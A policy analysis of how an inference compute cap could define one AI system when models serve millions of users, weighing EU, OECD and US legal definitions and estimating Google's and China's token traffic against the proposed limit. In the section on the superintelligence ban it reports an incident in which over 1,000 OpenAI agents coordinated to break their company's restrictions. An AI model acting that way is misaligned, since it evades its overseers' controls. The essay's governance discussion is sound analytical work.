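# Defining a single AI system when one model serves millions of users at once

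## What an inference cap limits and why counting systems is hard

An inference cap is a legal limit on how much computation one AI system may perform each second while it runs. No law contains one yet. It is one of several proposals for preventing superintelligence, AI that would outperform top human experts at essentially every mental task. Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or arithmetic operations, so a cap would limit FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Measuring FLOP/s on a rack of chips is fairly routine engineering. Deciding where one AI system stops and the next begins is much harder, because a company may run the same model on the same chips for millions of unrelated customers or for one customer with a very large project. A cap therefore needs an aggregation rule to determine which computations to add together and count as one system.

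### How one model serves many people

A modern AI model is mostly a list of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and inference is running the trained model to get output. Every copy of a model has the same weights. The model reads and writes text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word, and uses some or all of its weights (the active parameters) for each token. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per active parameter, or about two floating-point operations (FLOP).

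Most people use a model through a provider, a company that offers it as a service. Each conversation or task is a session with its own context. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) describes two phases of work within a session. The server first processes the user's prompt and stores the intermediate results in a cache. It then generates the reply one token at a time, reading the cache at each step.

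Handling requests one at a time would waste most of the hardware's capacity, since the chips would have to fetch the weights from memory again for every token of every reply. So the server groups requests into a batch. In each step it reads the weights once and applies them to every request in the batch. Requests join and leave between steps, so requests from unrelated users may share a chip for only a few seconds.

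Processing requests from different users in the same batch does not ordinarily mix their conversations. *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling* (2026) explains that attention, the part of the model that relates words to one another, combines each token only with earlier tokens in its own sequence. The requests in a batch share only the model's weights and the memory read that loads them. Sessions are isolated when nothing computed in one can affect another.

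Agents make it harder to decide which sessions belong to one system. An agent is a model running in a loop with tools, working towards a goal over many steps. An agent team is several agents whose work someone (often a coordinating agent) divides and combines. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents at the AI company Anthropic that reproduced a formal proof (one that a computer can check line by line) of Fermat's Last Theorem. The agents shared a database, so one agent could build on another's result even if the two ran on different machines. Sessions in different buildings can therefore be parts of one effort, while unrelated sessions can share a chip, so an aggregation rule based on hardware alone will get at least one of these cases wrong.

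### Aguirre's two limits

The most specific proposal for an inference cap is in *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published in March 2025. Aguirre asks the jurisdictions that host AI systems to impose two hard limits. The total computation used to produce any AI output, including training, could not exceed 10^27 FLOP, and no system could use more than 10^20 FLOP/s to produce outputs. Both limits are starting values that could be adjusted. Reporting would be required from lower thresholds of 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP/s, at first through good-faith quarterly estimates and later through cryptographic proof of the total computation behind each output.

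A system running at the full permitted rate would reach the permitted total in 10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, if all of that work fed into a single output. The limit on the total is a proxy for how capable a system can become, while the limit on the rate is meant to stop AI from "operating too quickly". Aguirre wants to prevent a runaway, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI and progress outpaces humans' ability to supervise it. He also warns that superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people and could form aggregates larger and more effective than any collection of humans. This last point matters for counting because a limit applied separately to each copy of a model would not restrict the aggregates.

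His wording also suggests this. In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, the rate limit applies to an AI system "of connected neural networks and other software", so its scope depends heavily on what counts as "connected". The proposal does not use the phrase consistently. The chapter's list of provisions attaches the same number to "AI model outputs", and the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human* prohibit any highly autonomous, general and intelligent *model* that runs above 10^20 FLOP/s. The *Appendixes* also give a fuller definition based on what could have influenced an output, but they approximate the rate of a steadily running network by the speed of its whole cluster of chips. These readings give nearly the same result for a laboratory running one experiment, but they can differ by a factor of millions for a chatbot with many users.

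Aguirre equates the reporting level, 10^18 FLOP/s, with about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, so the cap of 10^20 FLOP/s equals about 100,000 of them. He also estimates that a model needs 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s to handle text at human speed, so the cap would cover the reading and writing of about 10,000 to 100,000 people. His estimate of the compute needed is probably about a thousand times too high. It starts from 560 trillion FLOP per token for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. At two FLOP per active parameter, that would require 280 trillion active parameters, but according to the same essay, the largest models have trillions of weights in total. With 560 *billion* FLOP per token and his rate of seven tokens a second, one human-speed stream of text needs about 4 × 10^12 FLOP/s, and the cap allows about 25 million such streams. A system running at the cap could therefore be a mid-sized consumer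 service just as well as a single very large AI.

Aguirre suggests ways to enforce an inference cap. Chips could carry a hardware lock that lets them exchange data only with an approved list of other chips, or a "governor" (by default the chip's seller) could license computation in small increments and withhold the next licence. These measures would restrict a group of chips or a licensed user, but they wouldn't show whether the work on those chips is part of one system. Developers would face the same question well below the cap. Aguirre offers them relief from the strictest liability if their systems stay under a threshold at least ten times lower. To qualify, they would need credible estimates of a system's training computation and maximum inference rate, which they can't make without knowing what counts as the system.

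### Why attention moved from training to inference

Rules that use computing thresholds have so far applied them to training. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) compared the European, American and British instruments and found that none imposes a duty based on the computation a model uses once it is running. Focusing on training made sense while a model's abilities depended mainly on how much computation was used to train it.

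Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, argued that this dependence was weakening. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, started from the reasoning models that OpenAI introduced in 2024 with o1, which do better on hard problems when they compute for longer before answering. Earlier studies had suggested that ten times more inference on a task often helps about as much as three to ten times more training. Ord turned this into a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

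effective training = actual training + 0.7 × extra inference

By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation on a task (four orders of magnitude more) should perform like one trained with about 10^(24 + 2.8), or close to 10^27 FLOP. That is above the legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26, although the model has had no further training. Ord acknowledges that the rule has limits. Many techniques reach a plateau where more computation stops helping, and the gain is largest on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. But the plateaus were moving to higher levels of computation. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much computation as its smallest reasoning model.

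Ansari adds two other ways AI gains ability after training: software that turns a model into an agent with tools and lasting memory, and compression that lets capable models fit on consumer hardware.

Ord thought that fixing the existing thresholds by counting inference towards them would face "serious problems". A training threshold classifies the model itself, but a threshold that included inference would depend on how the model was used, so the same weights could be above it for one customer and below it for another. A revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), is milder. It says that inference scaling complicates training thresholds but regulators need not abandon them, and that they can test models with generous inference budgets when they assess risk. Neither version discusses a cap on FLOP/s, but the same objection applies to one, because each use of a set of weights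 has its own rate.

Ord points out that the chips used to train a frontier model can afterwards run a great many copies of it, and he cites an estimate of "millions" from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. If each task then takes a hundred times more inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies, though they do the same total amount of arithmetic.

### A draft treaty that needs no count

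A government that wants to stop superintelligence can avoid much of this difficulty by regulating training alone. The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants development of superintelligence halted, drafted a treaty along those lines. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring from 10^22. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* confirms that people could keep using existing models, including those trained above the limit. The draft lets inspectors restrict the FLOP/s of chips, but only to help them distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training and other prohibited workloads. The rules don't depend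 on how many users a chip serves.

A limit on training compute works because each training run produces a definite set of weights, and the compute used can be totalled for that set. The draft still has to count chips, and it requires monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 H100s or their equivalent. It also assumes that existing models are safe to run at any scale. In August 2025 the drafters judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough for their inference to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. They also conceded that it is far easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than to verify that an old one is not doing dangerous work. In the version for a 2026 conference, Scher and colleagues wrote that once a trained system could cause catastrophe through inference, governments would have to control inference too, by "more invasive measures". Teams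 of a thousand agents are a reason to revisit the August 2025 judgement, because if it is wrong, regulators will again face the problem of counting systems.

### Two fleets with the same reading

A provider's fleet is all the chips it uses to serve its models. Suppose two fleets each have 100,000 H100s running at a combined 10^20 FLOP/s, exactly at Aguirre's cap. The first runs ten million chats at 10^13 FLOP/s each. The second runs ten thousand agents at 10^16 FLOP/s each, all working for one firm on one project. The two fleets may use the same weights and draw the same power, and a meter on the chips would give the same figure for both.

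The two fleets are very different things to regulate. No part of the first fleet applies 10^20 FLOP/s to a single problem. The second is much closer to the fast, coordinated aggregate that Aguirre has in mind. A cap would treat them the same whether it applied to whole fleets, which would restrict both, or to single sessions, which would restrict neither.

Better metering would help only a little. Ansari found that all four large providers in the survey (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon) already record the tokens in each request and can trace requests to an account. But these records do not reliably show whether an answer went only to a person or into another agent's prompt.

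Four invented cases separate the difficulties, and each causes trouble for a different simple rule.

The first fleet, called Strangers, consists of ten million unrelated chats running on one provider's chips. The chats share weights, and usually batches, but have no common purpose. They would count as one enormous AI system under a rule that adds up everything running on one set of weights.

The second fleet, Team, consists of ten thousand coordinated agents run by one firm. Martin and colleagues' project is a real example at a tenth of the size. With Team, the rule that counts each session separately fails, because it treats the fleet as ten thousand small systems, each well within the legal limit.

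In Forum, agents belonging to many owners exchange messages in public. Nobody assigned them a common goal or could switch them all off. Yet one agent's post can change what thousands of others compute next, so the networks are "connected" in a plain sense of Aguirre's word, though it is much less clear whether they make up a system.

Mixed is a project that sends each piece of work to whichever of three companies' models does it best. Its owner knows it is a single project, but each company meters only its own part of the computation and doesn't have the other two companies' records.

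## How EU, OECD and US texts define models and systems

The European Union, the OECD (an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy democracies) and several American legislators have already defined AI systems, models or both, and a government drafting an inference cap could reuse some of their wording. None of these definitions, however, would let a regulator count the systems in a data centre. They separate AI from other software and models from the products built on them, and they determine which company owes which duty, but they don't specify when two running copies are one system.

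### The OECD definition and its European version

Most of the wording comes from the OECD. Its 2023 definition describes an AI system as a machine-based system that, for explicit or implicit objectives, "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Under the definition, these outputs can influence physical or virtual environments, and systems differ in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. Article 3(1) of the EU's 2024 AI Act adopts all these elements in slightly different words.

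Strangers is the fleet running ten million unrelated chats. A single session in it fits this definition because it takes in a prompt and works out a reply. The whole chat service also fits, as does any group of sessions. A regulator could therefore count one system or ten million without misreading the text. Team has the same problem, since each of its ten thousand agents fits the definition and so does the whole team.

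The word "objectives" doesn't settle how many systems there are in Team or Strangers, even though Team has one overall objective and Strangers has millions. The definition allows a single system to have several objectives, and it doesn't require everything that serves one objective to be a single system.

The OECD's explanatory memorandum of 2024 separates a system's build phase from its use phase and treats a model as a core component that the system uses to make inferences. One of its examples of adaptation is a speech recogniser that adjusts to an individual's voice. Two copies used by different people for a year would behave differently. The OECD did not say whether they would then be two systems.

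The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on Article 3(1) break the definition into seven elements. Much of the text is about separating AI from other software, for instance why basic data processing is not AI. Under the guidelines, "machine-based" covers hardware as well as software, so processors and memory are parts of an AI system. But on a shared server, the same processor is part of every system whose requests it handles, and the guidelines give no method for dividing it.

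### Models as parts of systems

The AI Act defines models separately from systems. Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into a variety of downstream systems or applications. Recital 97, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the Act's articles, describes models as essential components of AI systems that become systems only when something more is added, such as a user interface. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as a system based on a general-purpose AI model that can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or as part of other AI systems.

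This division would help a cap in one respect, by undercutting the argument that everything running on one set of weights is automatically one system. Weights alone are never a system, and the same weights can be used in thousands of products. But the Act distinguishes systems by product. Strangers is one chatbot, so it would most naturally count as one system with ten million sessions, and a cap based on that count would restrict it because many people use it.

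The number of AI systems in Team depends on who wrote the software, even though the computation and purpose are the same either way. If the firm rents a ready-made agent product, its ten thousand agents are uses of the provider's system, as are other customers' agents. If the firm writes its own coordinating program, it has probably put a new AI system into service for its own use, and the agents are parts of that system. Article 3(66) also allows for AI systems inside other AI systems, so the firm's program could be one system and each agent a separate one.

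The EU's most exact rule about what counts as the same AI applies to models. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treated anything the original provider does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Anyone else who modifies the model becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Their duties then cover only the modification. A modifier who cannot find out or estimate the original figure instead uses a third of a legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP if the original is in the Act's "systemic risk" class and 10^23 FLOP if it isn't. The Commission called the one-third test indicative and expected that few modifications at the time would meet it.

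A cap that counted by weights would need a rule of this kind to decide when altered weights are still the same model, especially for open-weight models that many people modify. The rule doesn't help with Strangers or Team, where nobody has altered the weights and each fleet runs one model. The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the Act, would not change any of the three definitions.

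### California and the problem of copies

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the safety of frontier models, defines an AI *model* in the words that Europe uses for a whole system. In the text published by the legal database Counsel Stack, a model is "an engineered or machine-based system" with some level of autonomy that infers how to generate outputs. The *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill in the Illinois General Assembly, has almost the same sentence but calls a model a "component of a system", which is closer to the European view.

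Whether "model" means a set of weights or a working installation matters little in SB 53, because the bill's main duties fall on developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A developer has to know whether it trained such a model, but does not need to know how many copies are running. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) described the bill as a "very light-touch approach" centred on transparency. The ambiguity would matter more in a cap, because a limit of "10^20 FLOP/s per model" could apply to each set of weights or to each working installation.

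An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to dealing with copies. The law journal article *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* explains that fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) with more than 3 × 10^25 operations would have produced a distinct "covered model", while fine-tuning with less would have produced only a "covered model derivative". This fixed threshold is close to the EU's threshold of one third of the original model's training compute if the original was trained with 10^26 operations, but if it was trained with 10^27, the EU threshold is about eleven times higher.

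SB 1047 also classed an unmodified copy of a covered model as a derivative, so that the developer's duty to be able to shut down every derivative it controlled would cover copies too. Of these texts, SB 1047 comes closest to treating two identical copies as two things.

Counting copies, however, would not distinguish Strangers from Team. One copy of the weights occupies a group of chips and serves a batch of requests. If each copy takes eight chips, a fleet of 100,000 chips holds 12,500 copies, whether it is answering ten million strangers or running one firm's agents. Because batched requests share a copy, counting copies is not the same as counting sessions, although *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes each text generation as using its own copy of the model.

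### The superintelligence ban

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would outlaw certain systems. It has not become law. Their summary of the same name, released before the bill, gives a definition with two alternatives. The first is an AI system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second is "AI systems" capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

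The wording changed by the time the bill came out. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the first alternative now covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, so matching it no longer seems to be enough. The bill would also pause work on "advanced" systems, those trained with 10^25 or more operations, until a new federal department has set rules.

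The pause depends on training, so the answer is the same for Strangers and Team if they use the same model. The ban depends on ability, and the missing definition matters there even though the bill sets no limit on FLOP/s. Suppose that none of Team's ten thousand agents exceeds human experts in most fields, but that together they do when they divide the work and share results. Someone has then deployed a superintelligent system only if the team counts as one system, and an evaluator who tested a single agent would find nothing illegal.

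The sponsors plainly had groups of agents in mind. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI exchanged tens of thousands of messages and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. The summary's second alternative uses the plural "AI systems", which might have covered such a group. Stan and Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, both put that alternative in the singular in their accounts of the released bill.

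Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes a further ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to deceive humans, to modify the system's own functions, or to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If ten agents each contributed a harmless-looking part of a weapon design, this list would also leave a regulator to decide whether to test the parts or the group.

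### A bill that would let officials slow inference

One American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, deals directly with the speed of inference but sets no cap on it. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would require large AI companies to be able to stop their systems and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to act after a serious incident.

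The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) defines an "artificial intelligence system" as either artificial intelligence, as defined in an existing federal statute, or any "system, software, hardware, tool, or other utility" that operates autonomously by using it. Such a system is a "covered technology" if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. The definition of a system is deliberately broad, so that a company can't escape a shutdown order by arguing that the dangerous part was only a tool. But this means that a model, an agent, a team of agents and the server they run on can all be "systems" at once.

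When writing the rules, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to throttle the "inference rate of a covered technology", users' access to the technology, and the computation allocated to it. The bill doesn't specify a unit for the inference rate. It could be tokens, requests or FLOP per second, although the bill's separate mention of computation suggests it isn't FLOP per second. If the covered technology is the model, throttling its inference rate to deal with a danger in one chat would slow all ten million chats in Strangers.

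The bill also includes a narrower requirement that companies be able to suspend access for "an account, user, or use pattern" that they or the Secretary have identified as a risk. This would work well on Team. The provider could suspend the firm's account without affecting other customers, and nobody would have to decide whether the agents were one system or ten thousand. "Use pattern" might also cover coordinated work spread over several accounts, though the bill does not define the phrase.

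This works because someone chooses a target after seeing a danger. A cap would apply all the time and to everyone, including customers who have given no cause for concern, so a provider would need to know in advance which sessions to add together. An agency could perhaps write a rule for which sessions to count together into the bill's definition of "covered technology" without a new statute, since the Secretary would have to update that definition within 90 days and then every year, taking into account the technology's capabilities and how companies deploy it. The rule would need to be precise, because a company that violated an emergency order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day.

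### Thresholds that stop at training

Numerical thresholds do not supply the count that the definitions lack. Ansari's September 2026 survey finds three regimes "silent" on inference: the AI Act's presumption that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, the 10^26 reporting threshold in a US executive order that President Trump later revoked, and Britain's non-statutory frontier code. The survey does not cover SB 53, but that law's threshold also refers to training.

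Ansari considers this omission harmful. Of the four known ways to get frontier abilities from a model below a training threshold, only using more computation when running it requires no further training, and none of the thresholds would count that computation.

Although the thresholds in these laws do not address systems in use, some other provisions do. The AI Act has many duties for such systems, including human oversight of high-risk systems, but these duties do not grow with FLOP/s. Some inference can also count toward the EU's training total. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that the total includes synthetic data generation, which usually means running one model to write training text for another. This inference counts because its output is meant for training.

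The Act's one measure of how widely a model is used is its number of registered users, which the Commission may consider when deciding whether to designate the model as a systemic risk. The Act presumes a high impact on the EU market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access. This measure ranks cases in the wrong order for an inference cap, because a provider serving Strangers could report millions of users, while Team, the case that worries advocates of a cap, adds one business customer.

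### What a cap could reuse

Defenders of these texts can fairly reply that they were not written for counting systems. The AI Act is largely product-safety law. If a model gives dangerous medical advice because of how its developer trained it, every copy has the same flaw, so it makes sense to treat the copies as one product when fixing it. A training-compute threshold also suits this approach, because the developer can calculate the figure once and it doesn't change with the number of users. Individual systems could be tracked by other means, just as road law defines a car but relies on number plates to keep track of each one.

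That is a good defence of the existing laws, but it doesn't help someone drafting a cap. Unlike cars, models served from a data centre don't come in obvious units, so it is unclear what the cap should apply to. If a legislature applied Aguirre's limit of 10^20 FLOP/s to any "AI system" within the meaning of Article 3(1), a court would have to decide whether the limit covered the whole fleet or each session.

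The existing texts could supply most of the other parts of a cap. The OECD and EU definition would determine which software the law covers. Recital 97 treats models as components, which would let one system contain several models. A cap needs this to cover Mixed, the project that divides its work among three companies' models. The Kill Switch Act defines an "affiliate" as a company that controls another, is controlled by it, or shares a controller with it. The bill uses this definition to add up revenue when deciding whether a company is large enough to regulate, and a cap could use it to add up computation.

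The EU's rule for totalling training computation is probably the most useful model for the sum itself. It covers computation "used across the activities and methods" intended to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment. It therefore gathers separate runs, possibly months apart and on different machines, according to their purpose. An equivalent rule for inference might read:

> An AI system's inference rate is the total FLOP/s used across all sessions, on any model, that a person and their affiliates run towards a common objective.

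Under this wording, each chat in Strangers would normally count as a separate system. Team would count as one system at 10^20 FLOP/s, and Mixed would also count as one system. Forum, where agents with different owners exchange messages in public, would mostly fall outside the rule, even if the agents came to work together closely.

Nearly every phrase in that sentence has a precedent, but "a common objective" does not, and the result for Team depends on it. A firm could describe its ten thousand agents as pursuing one objective or ten thousand smaller ones, and no definition in force or before Congress would give a regulator grounds to prefer the first description.

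## How much computation mass AI services use compared with the proposed cap

The wording of an aggregation rule matters in practice only if real services come close to Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. Google's AI services combined were probably near that cap by May 2026, but the largest known customers and agent teams use a small fraction of it.

### From tokens to FLOP/s

Companies usually report their traffic in tokens. At about two operations per active parameter for each token, the conversion is:

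FLOP/s ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

Google's traffic was more than 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month in May 2026, according to *I/O 2026*, the published version of a speech by its chief executive (Pichai, 2026). It was roughly 480 trillion a month a year earlier and 9.7 trillion the year before that. A month has about 2.6 million seconds, so the May 2026 figure is about 1.2 billion tokens a second.

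If the average token went through a model with 100 billion active parameters, Google was using 2 × 10^11 × 1.2 × 10^9 = 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP/s, more than twice the cap. With 20 billion active parameters, it was using 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s, about half the cap. Its usage would equal the cap at about 42 billion active parameters, which is an ordinary model size. Both model sizes are assumptions because Google doesn't disclose the real ones, so we can't tell from the public figures whether it was above or below the cap.

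Some of Google's traffic comes through its model APIs, which let developers connect their own software to its models. Pichai put API traffic at roughly 19 billion tokens a minute in May, about a quarter of Google's total if that total includes it. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) put it at about 22 billion in July, and *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reported nearly 32 billion in October, up from 7 billion a year before. The October figure is about 530 million tokens a second, so the APIs alone would reach the cap if the models serving them averaged 94 billion active parameters. If the rest of Google's traffic grew as fast as API traffic between May and October, the company as a whole would now reach the cap at an average of about 25 billion.

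China publishes national totals for daily AI token use. Liu Liehong, head of its National Data Administration, said daily use rose from just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025 to 100 trillion at the end of the year and 140 trillion by March 2026, according to a Fujian government page (2026). TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) put the figure above 500 trillion as of June.

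The figure more than tripled in three months, a surprisingly large rise that a change in what officials count could partly explain. But the order of magnitude is probably right. In July, a spokesman for the national statistics bureau, 国家统计局 (2026), also spoke of several hundred trillion tokens a day. In November, 第一财经's business news report *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026) still gave "over 500 trillion", which is best read as a minimum.

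| Traffic | Tokens per second | FLOP/s at 20 billion active parameters | FLOP/s at 100 billion | Average size that reaches the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products, May 2026 | 1.2 billion | 4.8 × 10^19 | 2.4 × 10^20 | 42 billion |
| Google, model APIs, October 2026 | 530 million | 2.1 × 10^19 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 94 billion |
| China, March 2026 | 1.6 billion | 6.5 × 10^19 | 3.2 × 10^20 | 31 billion |
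| China, June 2026 | 5.8 billion | 2.3 × 10^20 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 9 billion |

A whole country wouldn't count as one AI system under Aguirre's cap, so the Chinese total is useful mainly for showing that Google isn't a special case. A Chinese company with a fifth of the June traffic would have been handling almost exactly as many tokens as Google was in May, and the same doubt about model size would apply.

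### What could make the estimate wrong

Model size is the biggest unknown, and the estimate depends on the average across many models. Google's traffic includes AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, which Pichai said had over 2.5 billion monthly users. It also includes the Gemini chat app, where, according to Rijo, free accounts lost the Flash and Pro models in October and kept only Flash-Lite. Services for that many non-paying users have to be cheap to run, which suggests small models. If 90% of Google's tokens went through a model with 10 billion active parameters and 10% through one with 300 billion, the average would be 39 billion, just under the break-even point, and the large model would account for about three quarters of the computation.

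Cached input could lower the estimate a lot. When a prompt begins with text that the server has already processed, such as the earlier part of a long conversation, the server can often reuse the stored results. Those tokens need hardly any new computation but may still count toward a company's total. This matters most for agents, because they repeatedly read context, call tools and process the results, as TechNode notes. If 80% of the May tokens came from a cache, Google's computation would be a fifth of the figures above.

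Two other corrections go the other way. The formula leaves out the work of relating each token to the earlier ones, which grows with the length of the text. For a 60-layer model with an internal width of about 8,000, reading at a distance of 100,000 tokens adds roughly 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token, as much as the formula gives for 100 billion active parameters. (Many newer designs cut this cost, and most chats are far shorter.)

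The estimate also needs correcting for peaks, because dividing a month's tokens by the seconds in a month gives an average, while a cap on FLOP/s would apply at the busiest moment. An individual customer's use can be very uneven. 邢 (2026), a reporter for the newspaper *China City News*, quoted the chairman of a data company in Guizhou as saying that the company normally used 40 to 50 billion tokens a day but had used several hundred billion on its busiest day. Total use of a service with hundreds of millions of users would vary much less, though it would still have peaks because people in one region tend to be awake at the same time.

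Google's figure for May falls to about 10^19 FLOP/s assuming an 80% cache rate and small models. It rises to about 10^21 FLOP/s assuming large models, long texts that double the work per token, and a peak at twice the average. The true value is probably nearer the middle, but nobody outside the company could show whether Google was complying with a fleet-wide cap.

The uncertainty matters less if traffic keeps growing. Google's total rose about sevenfold in the year to May 2026. At that rate, about ten months of growth would increase computation as much as raising the average from 20 billion active parameters to 100 billion. A service safely under the cap on the low estimate would therefore not stay there for long unless its models shrank or its caching improved.

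### Checking against the number of chips

Aguirre equates 10^18 FLOP/s with about 1,000 H100s, so these estimates can also be tested by converting them to chips. At full speed, Google's May traffic would need about 240,000 H100s on the high assumption about model size and 48,000 on the low one. Chips that serve models usually run well below full speed because they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory. At 30% of full speed, a plausible round figure, the traffic would need about 800,000 or 160,000 H100s, respectively.

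Google probably has enough chips to supply the computation in either estimate. Pichai said that it can now spread a training run over more than 1 million TPUs, the AI chips it designs, at several sites. TPU generations differ widely in speed, but if the average one matched an H100, a million of them could perform up to 10^21 FLOP/s. That is ten times the cap and more than either estimate.

The same test is more informative for China. 每经网's *全国日均词元调用量实现千倍级增长* (2026), a short business news item, put the country's total AI computing capacity at the end of July at 2.45 million PFLOPS, or 2.45 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Processing 500 trillion tokens a day at 100 billion active parameters would take almost half of that capacity if every chip ran at full speed, and more than all of it if the chips ran at 30% of full speed. With 20 billion active parameters, it would take about a third at 30% of full speed.

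The average Chinese token probably takes much less computation than the high estimate assumes, either because the models are small or much of the input is cached. Chinese companies' use of chips abroad could also explain some of the gap, and capacity figures depend on the numerical precision used to measure the chips. I don't think this transfers directly to Google, which may serve a different mix of models, but it is some reason to lean towards the lower half of the range.

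Software can also change how much computation a given number of chips actually performs. 第一财经 described Mooncake, a serving system that uses one group of chips to read prompts and another to write the replies, and handles 75% more requests on the same amount of hardware. Whether a fleet exceeds the cap therefore depends on whether the regulator limits the arithmetic the fleet actually performs or the arithmetic its chips could perform. Google is somewhere around the cap if the limit applies to arithmetic performed. If it applies to capacity, a fleet of a million H100-class chips is ten times over the cap, even when few people are using it.

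### Streams, teams and customers

Computation is far below the cap when counted for a single stream of output rather than a whole fleet. For a model with 100 billion active parameters producing 100 tokens a second, which is much faster than anyone reads, the formula gives 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s. The cap would allow five million such streams at once.

| What is running, at 100 billion active parameters | Tokens per second | FLOP/s | Share of the cap |
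|---|---|---|---|
| One stream | 100 | 2 × 10^13 | 0.00002% |
| Customer using 1 trillion tokens a year | 32,000 | 6 × 10^15 | 0.006% |
| Team of 1,000 agents | 100,000 | 2 × 10^16 | 0.02% |
| Team of 10,000 agents | 1 million | 2 × 10^17 | 0.2% |
| Customer using 1 trillion tokens a day | 12 million | 2.3 × 10^18 | 2.3% |
| Google's internal developer tools, May 2026 | 35 million | 6.9 × 10^18 | 7% |

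The agent teams with known sizes are close to the third row. Anthropic used a team of 1,000 agents to reproduce the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the July 2026 incident at OpenAI involved somewhat more. If each agent ran one stream, either group would have used about a five-thousandth of the cap, and about a fiftieth of the 10^18 FLOP/s at which Aguirre would require reports.

That figure is rough because agents also process input. An agent that read ten fresh tokens for every token it wrote would use eleven times as much computation, and a thousand such agents would use about 0.2% of the cap. Faster output also increases computation per second. Pichai said that Google had a version of its Gemini 3.5 Flash model running 12 times as fast as other frontier models. A 100-billion-parameter model producing 1,200 tokens a second in one stream would use 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and a thousand such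 streams would still use only 0.24% of the cap.

The invented case of Team looks extreme against these figures. Its ten thousand agents reach the cap only because each uses 10^16 FLOP/s, as much as 500 ordinary streams. That could happen if every agent tried hundreds of approaches in parallel, but no known team works at that intensity. Strangers reaches the cap with ten million chats that each use only 10^13 FLOP/s, or half a stream. At this scale, a harmless fleet like Strangers is therefore more realistic than a worrying one like Team, which is still hypothetical.

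Large customers come closer to the cap than known teams do. According to Pichai, over 375 Google Cloud customers each processed more than a trillion tokens in the previous year. A trillion tokens a year is equivalent to about 320 streams running day and night. He also said that "top companies" were processing about a trillion tokens *a day*, which is 2.3% of the cap at 100 billion active parameters, so 43 such companies would fill it. He was encouraging them to move work from other frontier models to Google's, so some of that trillion was presumably going to its competitors. In that case each provider would see less than 2.3%, which is the difficulty that Mixed illustrates.

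If each customer counted as one system, a company using a trillion tokens a day would exceed Aguirre's reporting threshold under the high assumption about model size but fall below it, at 4.6 × 10^17 FLOP/s, under the low one. *Keep the Future Human* presents the scheme as placing requirements on only a few major companies. The reporting rule may cover more than that if it applies to heavy users of AI as well as the companies that run the chips.

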